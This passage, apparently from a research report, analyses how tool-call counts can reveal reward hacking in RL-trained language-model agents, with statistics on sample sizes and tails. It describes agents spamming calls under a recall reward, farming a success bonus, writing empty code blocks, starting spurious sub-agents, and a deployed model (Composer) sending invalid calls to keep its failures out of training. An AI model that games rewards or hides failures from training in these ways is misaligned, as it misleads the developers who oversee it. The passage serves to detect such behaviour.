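Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. With a χ² of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8, or 0.5 standard deviations. With a χ² of 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2) ÷ 0.8, or −0.25, so the rise in the proxy no longer guarantees that the true reward rose.

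Call counts can show that the divergence is large. The proof also works with whole episodes in place of single states and actions. The number of calls is a summary of an episode, and two policies can't differ more in a summary than they do in full (the data-processing inequality). So the χ² between two distributions of call counts is a lower bound on the χ² between the policies. If the reference policy made exactly one call in 20% of episodes and a later checkpoint does so in all of them, the counts alone give a χ² of 1 ÷ 0.2 − 1 = 4, the value at which the guarantee failed in the example above.

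Unchanged counts are little evidence that behaviour is unchanged. An agent that still makes its usual two searches but no longer reads the results has a χ² of zero on counts. A large divergence isn't necessarily bad either, because an agent can't improve much without behaving differently. Kim and colleagues compared their untrained and final models on 1,497 matched attempts, and the share that included a check of the work was 53.4% for the untrained model and 94.3% for the final one. In practice r is also unknown, but an evaluator could estimate it by grading a sample of the reference policy's episodes by hand.

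Small changes at each step can add up to a large divergence. If an agent's probability of stopping after each search falls from 50% to 25%, its average number of searches doubles from two to four. Laidlaw and colleagues show that keeping the choice at each step close to the reference policy's generally can't guarantee the true reward. This makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they expect it to matter for agents that use tools over many turns.

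*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested whether comparison with a trusted policy could detect reward hacking in simulated traffic and pandemic control. The researchers labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic, then measured how much each policy's choices differed from the trusted policy's. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranked a problematic policy above an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector reached 88.9% on a traffic task but only 45.2% on the pandemic task. Another reached 88.1% on the pandemic task and 57.1% on a different traffic task. No detector was reliable on every task, and a call count is a cruder measure of distance than any they used.

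The same experiments show why checking only the correlation between proxy and true reward can mislead. In most of the environments, the two remained positively correlated across the trained policy's own episodes, even where optimising the proxy had lowered the true reward.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose that between two checkpoints an agent's accuracy falls from 27% to 20% and its calls per question fall from 2.5 to 1. If each checkpoint answers n questions, the 95% margins of error on the two differences are

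accuracy: 1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n)

calls: 1.96 × √((s₁² + s₂²) ÷ n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the call count. The table assumes a standard deviation of 1.2 calls at both checkpoints.

| Questions per checkpoint | Margin on the 7-point fall in accuracy | Margin on the fall of 1.5 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 19.5 points | 0.55 calls |
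| 100 | 11.7 points | 0.33 calls |
| 500 | 5.2 points | 0.15 calls |

With 36 questions, the fall in calls is nearly three times its margin, while the fall in accuracy is lost in noise. To choose a sample size in advance, an evaluator can use

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) ÷ Δ²

where Δ is the difference to detect and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting it. For accuracy, p(1 − p) takes the place of s². The fall in calls needs only about 10 questions per checkpoint, although the formula is unreliable for samples that small. The fall in accuracy needs about 570. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this calculation for accuracy.

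A small test at every checkpoint is therefore enough to detect a large change in the number of calls, but not to show whether accuracy suffered. An accuracy change of −7 points, give or take 20, could equally come from an agent that has become more efficient or one that has stopped trying. So when the number of calls changes, the next step is to run a large accuracy test.

Picking out the most striking result from small tests is also misleading. Verma's best checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA with about 36 questions and 55.6% with 500, and its score on another dataset fell from 41.7% to 35.0%. Choosing the top score on a small test favours checkpoints that got lucky, and chance also tends to exaggerate the most alarming call count. Testing six measures at 20 checkpoints involves 120 comparisons, about six of which will look significant at the 5% level even if nothing has changed. *evalci*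 includes standard corrections for multiple comparisons.

Giving both checkpoints the same questions makes the test more sensitive, because the evaluator can take the difference on each question and so remove much of the variation in difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting such paired differences with their standard errors. For calls, the margin becomes

1.96 × √((s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂) ÷ n)

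where ρ is the correlation between the two checkpoints' counts. If ρ is 0.5, the margin with 36 questions falls from 0.55 to 0.39, which is the same gain as doubling the number of questions.

Repeated attempts at one question add less information than attempts at new questions. Eight attempts at each of 36 questions give 288 episodes, but if attempts at the same question have a correlation of 0.5, those episodes carry only as much information as 288 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 64 independent episodes. The simplest remedy is to average the attempts at each question and treat each average as one observation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

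These margins don't cover differences between training runs. In Verma's experiments, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random seed. By the same formula, it takes about 16 runs with each reward to establish that one produces accuracy 5 points higher than the other. Testing a single run on thousands of questions shows how that agent behaves, but another run with the same reward could turn out differently.

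They don't cover changes in the evaluation either. Verma tested one checkpoint twice with 500 questions per dataset and got averages of 30.8% and then about 23.1%. Verma has not found the cause but suspects a difference in something like the tool description, the search index or how the script extracts answers. The gap is larger than the 7-point fall in the example, so both checkpoints in a comparison should go through the same script, preferably on the same day if the tools query live services.

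### Medians and tails

The assumed standard deviation of 1.2 suits an agent that nearly always makes between one and five calls, but many agents have a few very long episodes. If 90% of episodes contain 2 calls and 10% contain 20, the mean is 3.8 and the standard deviation is 5.4. The margin with 36 questions per checkpoint is then about 2.5 calls, so a fall of 1.5 would go unnoticed. The sample size is best chosen after measuring the standard deviation on the reference policy.

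The median in this example is 2, which describes the typical episode well but would stay at 2 if the share of 20-call episodes rose to 40%. Tracking the tail requires a separate figure, such as the share of episodes above a threshold. A sensible threshold is the count that only 5% of the reference policy's episodes exceed, fixed before anyone looks at the new agent. The cap can also serve as the threshold. In the command-line software, the share of the coding agent's episodes that reached the cap fell from 31.6% to 9.8% with training, a much clearer change than the fall in the mean from 100.5 to 87.1. The share of episodes with no calls, or with exactly one, shows when an agent is giving up on its tools.

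Tail shares are proportions, so the sample sizes they need are closer to those needed for accuracy. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes about 140 questions per checkpoint. For a median, or any other statistic without a simple formula for its error, the evaluator can resample whole questions at random with replacement, recompute the statistic a few thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval.

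## When the number of calls runs up

When an agent's call count climbs out of control, the reward is usually the reason. Another call increases the reward, or at least doesn't reduce it, while finishing brings less reward or risks failure. How easily an evaluator notices depends on how many calls the task takes when done honestly and how many the software allows.

### A reward for coverage alone

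The chemistry agent that called everything is the best-documented case. *One Policy Is Enough* trained Qwen-2.5-7B for 100 steps with each of four rewards and tested every version on the same 200 questions. It skipped the usual warm-up on worked examples so that only the reward would shape the agent's behaviour. The agent could take up to 16 turns, with one call per turn.

One of the rewards was pure recall, the share of gold calls that the agent made with the right tool and arguments. It did not depend on the answer. The other three used F1 instead of recall, so they also fell when precision fell.

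| | Recall only | Three rewards with a precision term |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per question (gold chains average 3.15) | 18.33 | 3.06 to 3.16 |
| Calls to a tool the agent had already used | 49.6% | 0.6% to 3.9% |
| Episodes that used up the budget without an answer | 97.0% | 0% |

The recall-only agent reached a recall of 98.25%, the highest of the four, with a precision of 19.7%. The benchmark marks a missing answer as wrong, so this agent can't have answered more than about 3% of the questions correctly. The untrained model got 54% right, so training to maximise recall had almost eliminated correct answers.

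The difference between the rewards comes down to what one more call does to the score. Suppose the gold chain has three calls and the agent has already made all of them. Every further call is then wasted:

| Calls made | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 86% |
| 8 | 100% | 55% |
| 16 | 100% | 32% |

The last row is very close to the F1 of 32.8% that the researchers measured for the recall-only agent.

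An agent doesn't know when it has made all the needed calls, so it matters what happens when another call might help. With M matched calls, N calls made and G gold calls,

F1 = 2M ÷ (N + G)

If the next call has a probability p of matching a gold call that the agent hasn't yet made, the expected F1 rises only when

p > M ÷ (N + G)

The right-hand side is half the current F1, so an agent with an F1 of 80% should make another call only if that call has a better than 40% chance of being needed. Under recall, any chance above zero is enough, and a call with no chance of being needed doesn't lower the score. The model doesn't calculate any of this, but training compares several attempts at each question. Under recall, attempts that tried more tools tended to score higher, and none lost points for unneeded calls.

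The recall–precision identity implies 15.7 calls per question, which is more plausible than the 18.33 in the table because 97% of episodes using 16 calls each would alone contribute 15.5 to the average. The larger figure might include requests the agent wrote after its budget ran out, or several requests in one turn. For the agent trained on F1 over tools and arguments, the identity gives 3.0 calls and the table 3.06, so the mismatch matters only for the runaway agent. Even 15.7 calls is about five times as many as the untrained model made.

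These results come from one small model on one benchmark, trained with one random seed. The gap between 3 calls and 16 is probably too wide to be due to luck. A warm-up on worked examples might have prevented the increase in calls, since those examples all end in an answer. The researchers also didn't test recall combined with a reward for the right answer. Adding an answer term to F1 made training less stable, but that term required the agent to repeat each tool's result exactly. Only 57% of the numerical results matched exactly, although 92% were within 1%, so the agent often lost credit for rounding.

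### A tool that always reported success

In *Learning to Present*, Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to research a topic and build a slide presentation. The agent had 14 tools and up to 35 turns. After each action, its reward was the change in the deck's quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, plus an adjustment of 0.01 for an action that succeeded, −0.02 for one that failed, and 0.1 for successfully finalising the deck.

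One of the tools reviewed the deck and always returned success, even when there were no slides. At checkpoint 300, the agent took two productive actions and then called this tool on the remaining 33 turns. By checkpoint 1000, it called the tool on all 35 turns, made no slides, and collected 35 × 0.01 = 0.35 points.

| Checkpoint | Average training reward around that point | Deck quality | Briefs completed |
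|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.66 | 0.724 | 95.8% |
| 300 | −0.38 | 0 | 0% |
| 1000 | about −0.1 | 0 | 0% |

The training reward began near −0.95, so roughly two-thirds of its rise came after the best checkpoint, while the agent was becoming useless. The high variance in reward around step 300 was also misleading. Kumar and Arunachalam at first took it as a sign that the agent was still trying varied approaches, but when they tested that checkpoint, they found that the variety was left over from the original model.

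They blame the 0.01 bonus and two features of the training set-up. They did not penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, and they compared only two attempts at a time. With two attempts, the higher-scoring one always gets an advantage of +1, so a 0.01 lead from a pointless review counts as much as a lead from a finished deck.

The bonus may not have been necessary. The training score also deducted 2 points for output that the software couldn't parse and 1 point for a call that failed. In the later stages the highest score was exactly 0, which Kumar and Arunachalam attribute to successful review calls. If they are right, a review call earned no points in training but avoided the deductions, so it would still have been a better choice than making slides, which the model often did badly.

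### When a high count is a weak alarm

In the chemistry run, anyone would have noticed the problem from the call count alone. The slide agent's count stood out much less, because making a presentation takes many calls anyway. Three larger models that completed every brief averaged between 18.3 and 29.2 turns, and the agent itself averaged 22.3 at checkpoint 200, when it was still healthy. After it collapsed, it took 35 turns, which is only 1.6 times its healthy count, barely above Verma's warning level of 1.5, and 1.2 times the count for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which made good decks.

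The cap limits how alarming a count can look. The largest possible ratio is

cap ÷ baseline calls per question

which was about 5 for the chemistry agent and 1.6 for the slide agent. With Sonnet as the reference policy, an alarm set at 1.5 could never have gone off. It is worth doing this division before relying on a threshold. When the ratio is small, the share of episodes that reach the cap is a better warning than the mean.

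The slide agent's collapse is obvious from its productive-call ratio, which was 0 out of 35 at checkpoint 1000 and 2 out of 35 (6%) at checkpoint 300. Kumar and Arunachalam don't report the ratio for the healthy agent, but it was at least 31% at checkpoint 200, because the agent made an average of 7.0 slides in 22.3 turns and each slide took at least one call. This estimate is conservative because it doesn't count research or planning calls as productive.

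The normalised entropy of tool choice also fell to zero by checkpoint 1000. At checkpoint 300 it would have been about 0.1, assuming the two productive actions used different tools. Entropy is easier to compute than the productive-call ratio because nobody has to judge the calls. But it would miss an agent that alternated among several harmless tools, such as those for reviewing the deck and fetching a slide's text, without changing anything.

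A low call count wouldn't have been reassuring either. GPT OSS 120B, the weakest model in the comparison, completed 31% of the briefs. It averaged 6.5 turns because it often failed to follow the required call format.

### Search spam under an answer-only reward

The chemistry and slide agents were both rewarded for calls in some way. Verma reports that a search agent also made far more calls than the questions needed when its reward was only the overlap between its answer and the reference answer. Many of its queries were nearly identical, and accuracy didn't improve. The full reward had four other terms, which covered grounding, tool use, repeated queries and malformed calls.

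Verma's explanation is plausible. An extra search occasionally finds something useful and rarely does harm, so if searching isn't penalized, the number of searches can drift upwards, which can look like diligence on a dashboard.

The evidence is limited, though. Verma gives no call counts for the spamming, so we can't tell whether the agent made twice as many searches as it needed or ten times as many. If the four-turn cap from Verma's earlier runs still applied, the agent can't have made more than a few extra searches per question, unless it sent several in one turn.

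The run, which Verma stopped near step 600, also removed all four terms at once, so it can't show which of them had been preventing the spam. A separate run that removed only the cost term would have been the right test, but Verma paused it near step 250 and draws no final conclusion from it. A test of the repetition term had produced no results. Verma still grades the evidence from the overlap-only run as strong. That may be fair for the finding that training collapsed, but seems generous for the claim about searches.

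Other agents with similar rewards did not flood their tools with calls. Verma's earlier versions, also trained on correctness alone, often answered from memory when they should have searched. Jin and colleagues' agent searched more as its answers improved, and the correctness-only agent in *Making Every Tool Call Count* made wasteful calls, but not an extreme number of them. Rewarding only the answer seems to leave the number of searches loosely constrained, so it can go up or down. Verma's run is evidence that such a reward allows spam, but not that it usually produces spam or that a penalty on tool calls is what prevents it.

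### Sub-agents without a real division of labour

Some agents can start other agents, so the number of sub-agents can also run up. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes how the company trained an orchestrator model that splits a task among sub-agents working at the same time. Kimi, Moonshot's AI service, allows up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls per task.

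An untrained orchestrator tends to do everything itself. To encourage delegation, Moonshot added a reward for creating sub-agents:

reward = λ₁ × sub-agents created + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished + task score

The bonus for creating sub-agents can encourage what *Kimi K2.5* calls "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts many sub-agents without dividing the work meaningfully. The term for finished subtasks is meant to discourage this, and Moonshot gradually reduced both λs to zero so that only the task score counted by the end. *Kimi K2.5* classes spurious parallelism as reward hacking but doesn't report how often it occurred or how many sub-agents were involved. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists the same problem as a recurring failure called "pseudo-parallelism", but doesn't establish the size of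 the risk either.

More sub-agents can also be a sign of progress. In Moonshot's successful training run, parallelism and accuracy rose together, so an evaluator who stopped training because the number of sub-agents was rising would have ended a good run. On tasks that require gathering many separate facts, the trained system scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast.

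Moonshot limits episodes by "critical steps" instead of total steps. An episode is divided into stages, and each stage counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose a task requires reading 30 pages, one per step, and the orchestrator needs one step to start its sub-agents.

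| Arrangement | Sub-agents | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reads everything | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Ten sub-agents read three pages each | 10 | 31 | 4 |
| One sub-agent reads everything, nine do one trivial step each | 10 | 40 | 31 |
| Ten sub-agents read three pages each, 90 more reread three pages each | 100 | 301 | 4 |

The third arrangement has as many sub-agents as the second but saves no time, which is clear from the critical steps. The nine trivial subtasks would still count as finished, so the term for finished subtasks might not expose them. In the fourth arrangement, 90 sub-agents do nothing useful. Total calls rise almost tenfold, but critical steps don't change because the waste happens in parallel. Critical steps measure waiting time, so an evaluator looking for waste also needs the total number of calls.

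*SwarmBench* (2026), which tests language models as orchestrators, measures the amount of parallel work separately from its benefit. The parallelism rate is the average number of sub-agents running at once, and the parallelism gain is the time the work would take in sequence divided by the time it took. Moonshot's K2.5 had the highest rate, but its gain was no better than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a slightly lower rate. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with a moderate rate. The number of sub-agents is therefore a poor guide to how well a model divides up its work, though these results are not evidence of reward hacking.

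Useless sub-agents may inflate even the gain. If the time in sequence includes their work, as the definition suggests, the fourth arrangement has a gain of 301 ÷ 4, or about 75, compared with about 8 for the second. Dividing a single agent's time on the same task by the actual time avoids this and gives 7.5 for both.

### Why the agent doesn't stop

Agents don't always make more calls when extra calls carry no penalty. Two of the three F1 rewards in the chemistry experiment compared sets of tool names, so calling the same tool again didn't lower the score. The agents trained on them still repeated a tool in at most 3.9% of calls. A repeat couldn't raise the score either, so these rewards gave no incentive to repeat. Under recall, another call might match something and raise the score, and this small chance was enough to push the number of calls up. The 100 training steps may also have been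 too few for a slow drift to appear, since the slide agent was still working well after 200.

What the agent gives up or risks by finishing also matters. The chemistry agent earned nothing for an answer, and answering ended its chance to match more calls. The slide agent could earn much more by making slides, but only through actions that might fail.

A student project at Stanford University produced the same trade-off in a much simpler system. A controller with about 7,000 parameters chose among eight actions, such as editing a faulty program, running its tests or stopping, while an unmodified language model wrote the code. The controller earned 1 point for stopping when all the tests passed. With added bonuses for testing and related behaviour, 31% of its actions were running tests and 4% were stopping, compared with 8% and 19% under a reward that penalized resource use. It solved none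 of the 29 held-out problems in any of five runs with different random seeds, although in four of the runs it had solved most of a smaller test set early in training. The students had already restricted the main testing bonus to the first test after each edit. The controller is far smaller than a language model, but this is the only one of these cases with repeated runs.

Developers of multi-agent systems seem to have paid little attention to stopping. Zhang searched 84 works on such systems and related topics and found no reinforcement-learning method that explicitly trained a system to decide when to stop.

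An agent that never finishes is easy to spot, and it could usually exploit its reward better by doing the task and then adding useless calls. The table compares the two strategies using the slide agent's published reward formula, assuming that every action succeeds and that the deck reaches the quality of checkpoint 200.

| What the agent does | Quality | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews an empty deck for 35 turns | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
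| Makes the deck and finalises it on turn 22 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 1.03 |
| Makes the deck, reviews it 13 times, and finalises it on turn 35 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 1.16 |

The collapsed agent earned about a third of what honest work would have earned. A more capable agent, or a longer training run that avoided the collapse, might find the third strategy. That agent would complete every brief as well as the honest agent, so neither outcome measures nor the never-answered share would reveal the hacking. Its call count would be 1.6 times the honest agent's, and its productive-call ratio could still be as high as 22 ÷ 35, or 63%. The clearest evidence would be the order of its calls, which would include 13 consecutive reviews of a deck that was no longer changing.

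## When the number of calls falls to a minimum

A reward can also push the number of calls down to one or zero, especially if each further call lowers the reward or risks lowering it.

### A search agent that settled on one query

Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter search agent with a reward made of five terms:

reward = F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × malformed calls

F1 is the answer's overlap with the reference answer, and each w is a fixed weight. The other four terms reward or penalise how the agent searches. The formula adds the terms independently, so an episode with a wrong answer can still score well on those four.

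| Term | Depends on | Value for a wrong answer after one query |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Words shared by the answer and the reference answer | Low or zero |
| Grounding bonus | Words shared by the answer and the retrieved passages | High if the answer copies a passage |
| Cost penalty | Number of calls or turns | The lowest possible for an agent that searches |
| Redundancy penalty | Similarity between queries | Zero, because a single query can't repeat another |
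| Malformed-call penalty | Calls that don't parse | Zero if the one query is well formed |

An agent that sends one tidy query and copies a phrase from the results therefore gets close to the best possible score on four of the five terms, whatever the phrase is. Verma's timeline of the run suggests that this is roughly what happened:

| Step | Training score | Held-out exact match | Grounding | Queries per question |
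|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Improving | "Controlled" |
| 1000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | About 88% | About 1 |
| 1302 | Collapse | Bad | Misleading | – |
| 1416 | Second collapse | Bad | – | – |

At step 1000, the agent looked well behaved on every measure except accuracy. Its answers matched its sources and it searched sparingly, but it got about a quarter fewer questions right than at step 500. At step 1302, its outputs grew so long that they hit the length limit, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1416.

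Verma's account of this run is inconsistent in two places. Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but the timeline shows about one query per question. The timeline is more believable, because Verma also reports that the cost and redundancy terms improved during the run, which wouldn't happen if the agent were searching more. Verma also dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1302, although accuracy had already fallen by 7 points at step 1000. Step 1302 seems to be when the training failed visibly. Someone watching held-out accuracy could have stopped the run about 300 steps earlier.

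The fall in accuracy is a little uncertain. If the averages came from the small tests that Verma used during training, with about 36 questions from each of six datasets, the margin of error is about 8 points. The size of the fall in queries is also unclear because there is no figure for step 500.

Verma concludes from the second collapse that the structure of the reward was the root cause, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Doubling the output limit makes length a less likely cause but leaves others. In a later experiment, Verma removed the correctness gate that had replaced this design and went back to adding the reward terms independently. The agent got worse, but training didn't collapse. That run probably also had a safeguard against the model's outputs becoming too uniform, which may have prevented a collapse. The reward structure is a good explanation for the drop in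 accuracy, but the collapse may have needed something else as well.

### Why one query scored best

The grounding bonus gives the agent a reason to search once. If the agent answers from memory, there are no passages to match, so it can't get the bonus, while a single search supplies passages to copy from. A second search adds to the cost penalty and may add a redundancy penalty, so it can increase the total reward only if it makes the answer more accurate.

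A second search is often worth its penalty. If it raises the expected F1 by 0.2 and the penalty is 0.05, the agent should make it. But when the agent gets a question wrong however often it searches, F1 is the same for every attempt, so the rewards differ only in their other terms. The table shows four attempts at such a question, with an invented reward of 0.20 for a grounded answer and an invented penalty of 0.05 for each query.

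| Attempt | F1 | Grounding | Cost | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No query | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |
| One query | 0 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.15 | +1.34 |
| Two queries | 0 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 | +0.45 |
| Three queries | 0 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.05 | −0.45 |

Training reinforces the single query most strongly, although all four answers are wrong. Verma had stopped dividing by the standard deviation in earlier runs. If this run did the same, the numbers in the last column would be smaller but in the same order.

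A weak agent is most likely to fail on every attempt when a question needs several facts. These questions also need several searches, so training may discourage further searches where the agent needs them. Verma's log audits partly fit this explanation. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, the main type of failure late in training was what Verma calls "lazy collapse".

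This explanation is plausible, but no experiment isolated the cost term in this run. *SAAS* (2026) provides a cleaner test by comparing a search agent rewarded only for its answers with one that also received a fixed penalty for searching. The penalised agent's searches dropped sharply, its accuracy was lower, and its training collapsed around step 250. *SAAS* attributes the lower accuracy mainly to the agent skipping needed searches.

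### Guessing without tools

The number of tool calls can fall to zero if an agent can earn reward without using tools. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a search agent that could make up to 100 tool calls per episode in training. An early version of its reward included a bonus for putting the final answer in a box. The agent learned to collect the bonus by guessing without making any calls.

The developers removed the bonus and now give a positive reward only if the agent has made at least two successful calls. This rules out guessing with no calls, but an agent could still qualify by making two perfunctory searches and then guessing. The share of episodes with exactly two calls is therefore worth tracking under a rule like this.

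Agents can skip their tools even when the reward depends only on the answer. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) examined search agents trained this way and looked for three kinds of poor behaviour: not searching at all, repeating a query, and sending an invalid query. In episodes with any of these, exact-match scores were lower and the agent found the needed evidence less often. Some of that gap may reflect harder questions, since an agent that can't find something is more likely to repeat a query.

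### One block of code per question

Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyesV2*, saw an agent first stop using a tool and then settle on using it exactly once. They tried, using only reinforcement learning, to teach Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that takes images and text, to write Python code for tasks such as cropping an image or doing a calculation. Early in training, the model occasionally wrote code, but the code was often buggy or failed to run. The model gradually stopped writing code and produced a short chain of reasoning followed by an answer.

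This hardly counts as reward hacking. If most of a model's code fails, answering directly is the better policy, at least until the model learns to write working code. The designers wanted the model to use tools, but the reward did not require it.

Hong and colleagues then added a bonus for writing code, taken from an earlier system called DeepEyes. At first the model wrote code that ran. But with further training it converged on exactly one code block per question, usually containing only placeholder comments. This is clearly reward hacking. One block was evidently enough to earn the bonus, and a comment is easier to write than a working program and cannot crash.

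Hong and colleagues eventually trained the model on worked examples of tool use before starting reinforcement learning. After that, a reward for accuracy and formatting was enough to keep the agent using its tools without a bonus.

*CodeDance* (Song, Li et al., 2025) includes the log of a similar episode from an agent trained with a DeepEyes-style bonus. The model correctly answered 5, and its code block contained only a comment that the task needed no code. The log records a tool success rate of 1.0 and a total score of 1.8, despite a format score of −1. The accuracy score was only 1.0, so this block probably contributed a large part of the total.

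According to Song and colleagues, the DeepEyes bonus applies only when the answer is correct. The model could meet that condition here just by looking at the image. Even when a behavioural reward requires a correct answer, an agent can still collect it by making empty calls on questions it finds easy.

### The spread of the count

The mean number of calls may not change when an agent settles on a fixed number. Suppose a good agent writes no code on 40% of questions, one block on 30%, two on 20% and three on 10%. It averages one block per question, with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that writes one empty block every time also averages one, but its standard deviation is zero. The share of questions with exactly one block rises from 30% to 100%, which is obvious even in a small sample.

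Song and colleagues tested different rewards on seven benchmarks, which ranged from counting objects to mathematics. Their results suggest that the code bonus had this effect:

| Training | Average accuracy | Average turns | Range across benchmarks | Code that ran successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 62.6% | 1.71 | 1.09 to 2.84 | 96% |
| Plus a reward for accuracy and format | 66.8% | 1.42 | 1.00 to 2.17 | 97% |
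| Plus the DeepEyes-style bonus | 65.6% | 2.26 | 2.01 to 2.65 | 97% |

With the bonus, the agent averaged a little over two turns on every benchmark. If the final answer counts as a turn, as seems likely, the agent wrote about one block of code whatever the task. The standard deviation of the seven benchmark averages fell from 0.45 to 0.20. The mean rose, so an evaluator looking only for a falling count would have missed the problem. The success rate of the code didn't change. The turn counts are averages for whole benchmarks, so they don't show how much the count varied from question to question.

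An evaluator who has several attempts at each question can split the variance into two parts:

variance of the count = variance of the questions' averages + average variance within a question

A competent agent may well make about the same number of calls each time it answers a given question, because it has learned how many that question takes. But its average number of calls should still differ between questions. If those differences disappear, the number of calls no longer depends on the question. The comparison needs a reference policy on the same questions, because a good agent's count wouldn't vary either on a test set where every question takes one search.

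Variation in the number of queries between attempts at the same question also matters for training with GRPO. Once every attempt makes exactly one query, no two-query attempt can score higher, so training can't reinforce a second search even where it would have helped. The agent may therefore keep making one query even if the designers lower the penalty on queries. It is better to intervene while the number of queries still varies.

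A sudden rise in variance is also a warning sign. Verma, for example, saw runs in which turn counts became erratic before the reward fell.

### Avoiding risky calls in a deployed product

Cursor, which makes a code editor, found agents avoiding tool calls in a product with real users. Its coding model, Composer, learns from how users respond to its work, and Cursor can release an updated version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the model found gaps in this process.

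Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then began sending invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by including the invalid calls as negative examples.

Jackson and colleagues say that the model broke these calls deliberately, but a simpler mechanism could produce the same behaviour. Discarding an example that contains a broken call has no direct effect on the probability of such calls. But valid attempts that fail become less likely, and since probabilities must add up to one, broken calls become relatively more likely. This happens mostly on hard tasks because valid attempts fail more often on them.

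An evaluator who also discards episodes with broken calls would be misled in the same way. Suppose an agent solves 90% of 50 easy tasks and 20% of 50 hard ones, for a total of 55. If it starts making broken calls on all the hard tasks and the evaluator drops those episodes, its measured success rate rises from 55% to 90%, while the number of tasks it solves falls to 45. The share of failed calls on hard tasks would reveal this if the log includes requests that didn't parse.

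Composer also learned to avoid editing code by responding to risky requests with a clarifying question. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became a worse option than editing. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward. Cursor published this rate only as a chart, so the size of the drop is hard to determine.

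The number of editing calls would have revealed this, but the total number of tool calls might not have, since an agent can read many files before asking a question. Some measures of quality might even have improved. For example, Cursor tracks whether an agent's edits remain in the user's code, and a model that makes only safe edits should do well on that measure.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in a deployed product, because users who want to get something done will object. This is probably true of hacks that affect the reward users generate. But the broken calls kept the evidence from reaching training, and monitoring, rather than user objections, exposed the clarifying questions.

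### Telling avoidance from efficiency

A falling count can also mean that the agent has become more efficient. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) trained a medical search agent and tested it on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of tool calls on correctly answered questions from 28.09 to 24.01 on one version and from 40.03 to 37.12 on the other. Accuracy rose by about 2 points on both, and the agent finished more questions within its budget. If the newly solved questions were harder than the rest, they would have raised the average, so the real saving may be larger.

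This agent still made dozens of calls after training. Verma's agent ended up making only as many calls as it needed to earn the grounding bonus, and its accuracy fell. But *SAAS* found that an agent can answer more questions without searching as training goes on, so it can need fewer searches for the same questions.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, developed a more direct test of whether a model is taking a shortcut. They assume that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem. To measure effort, they cut off the model's written reasoning at various points, force the model to answer, and record the average reward each time. If the model can earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning, the rest probably wasn't needed. Their score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept, so a high score means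 little effort.

The experiments used models trained with planted loopholes, such as a correct answer disguised as the problem's ID number. The score rose sharply when a model began to exploit the loophole and stayed flat for a model trained without one. The length of the reasoning didn't distinguish the two, because it changed in similar ways for both. A model can copy the answer and still write a long justification, just as a search agent can make unnecessary calls.

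An evaluator could apply the same idea to tool calls by stopping an episode before each call and forcing the agent to answer. If the agent's answers are as good before its only search as after it, the search probably only served to earn a bonus. The result still needs a baseline, because a model can also answer early when a question is easy. Wang and colleagues use the model's average score before reinforcement learning as the baseline, assuming that the model wasn't hacking at that point. They also excluded one small model from a coding test because it had stopped writing reasoning, which left nothing to cut. An agent that makes no calls would pose the same problem.

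## When the count looks normal but the calls do no work

An agent can make as many tool calls as an honest one even though its calls contribute nothing, or contribute something the designers didn't want. Counting calls won't detect this, so the evaluator needs a test that examines what the calls do.

| What the agent does | Why the count looks normal | Test that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and ignores the results | It searches as often as an honest agent | Alter the results and see how the agent responds |
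| Uses a tool for one thing and implies it did another | The log shows an ordinary tool call | Read the call's text and what came back |
| Calls a tool because of an irrelevant feature of the prompt | Most prompts lack that feature | Run the same questions with and without the feature |
| Looks up the solution to a problem it was meant to solve | Finding the solution takes real work with tools | Block access to the solution and run the test again |
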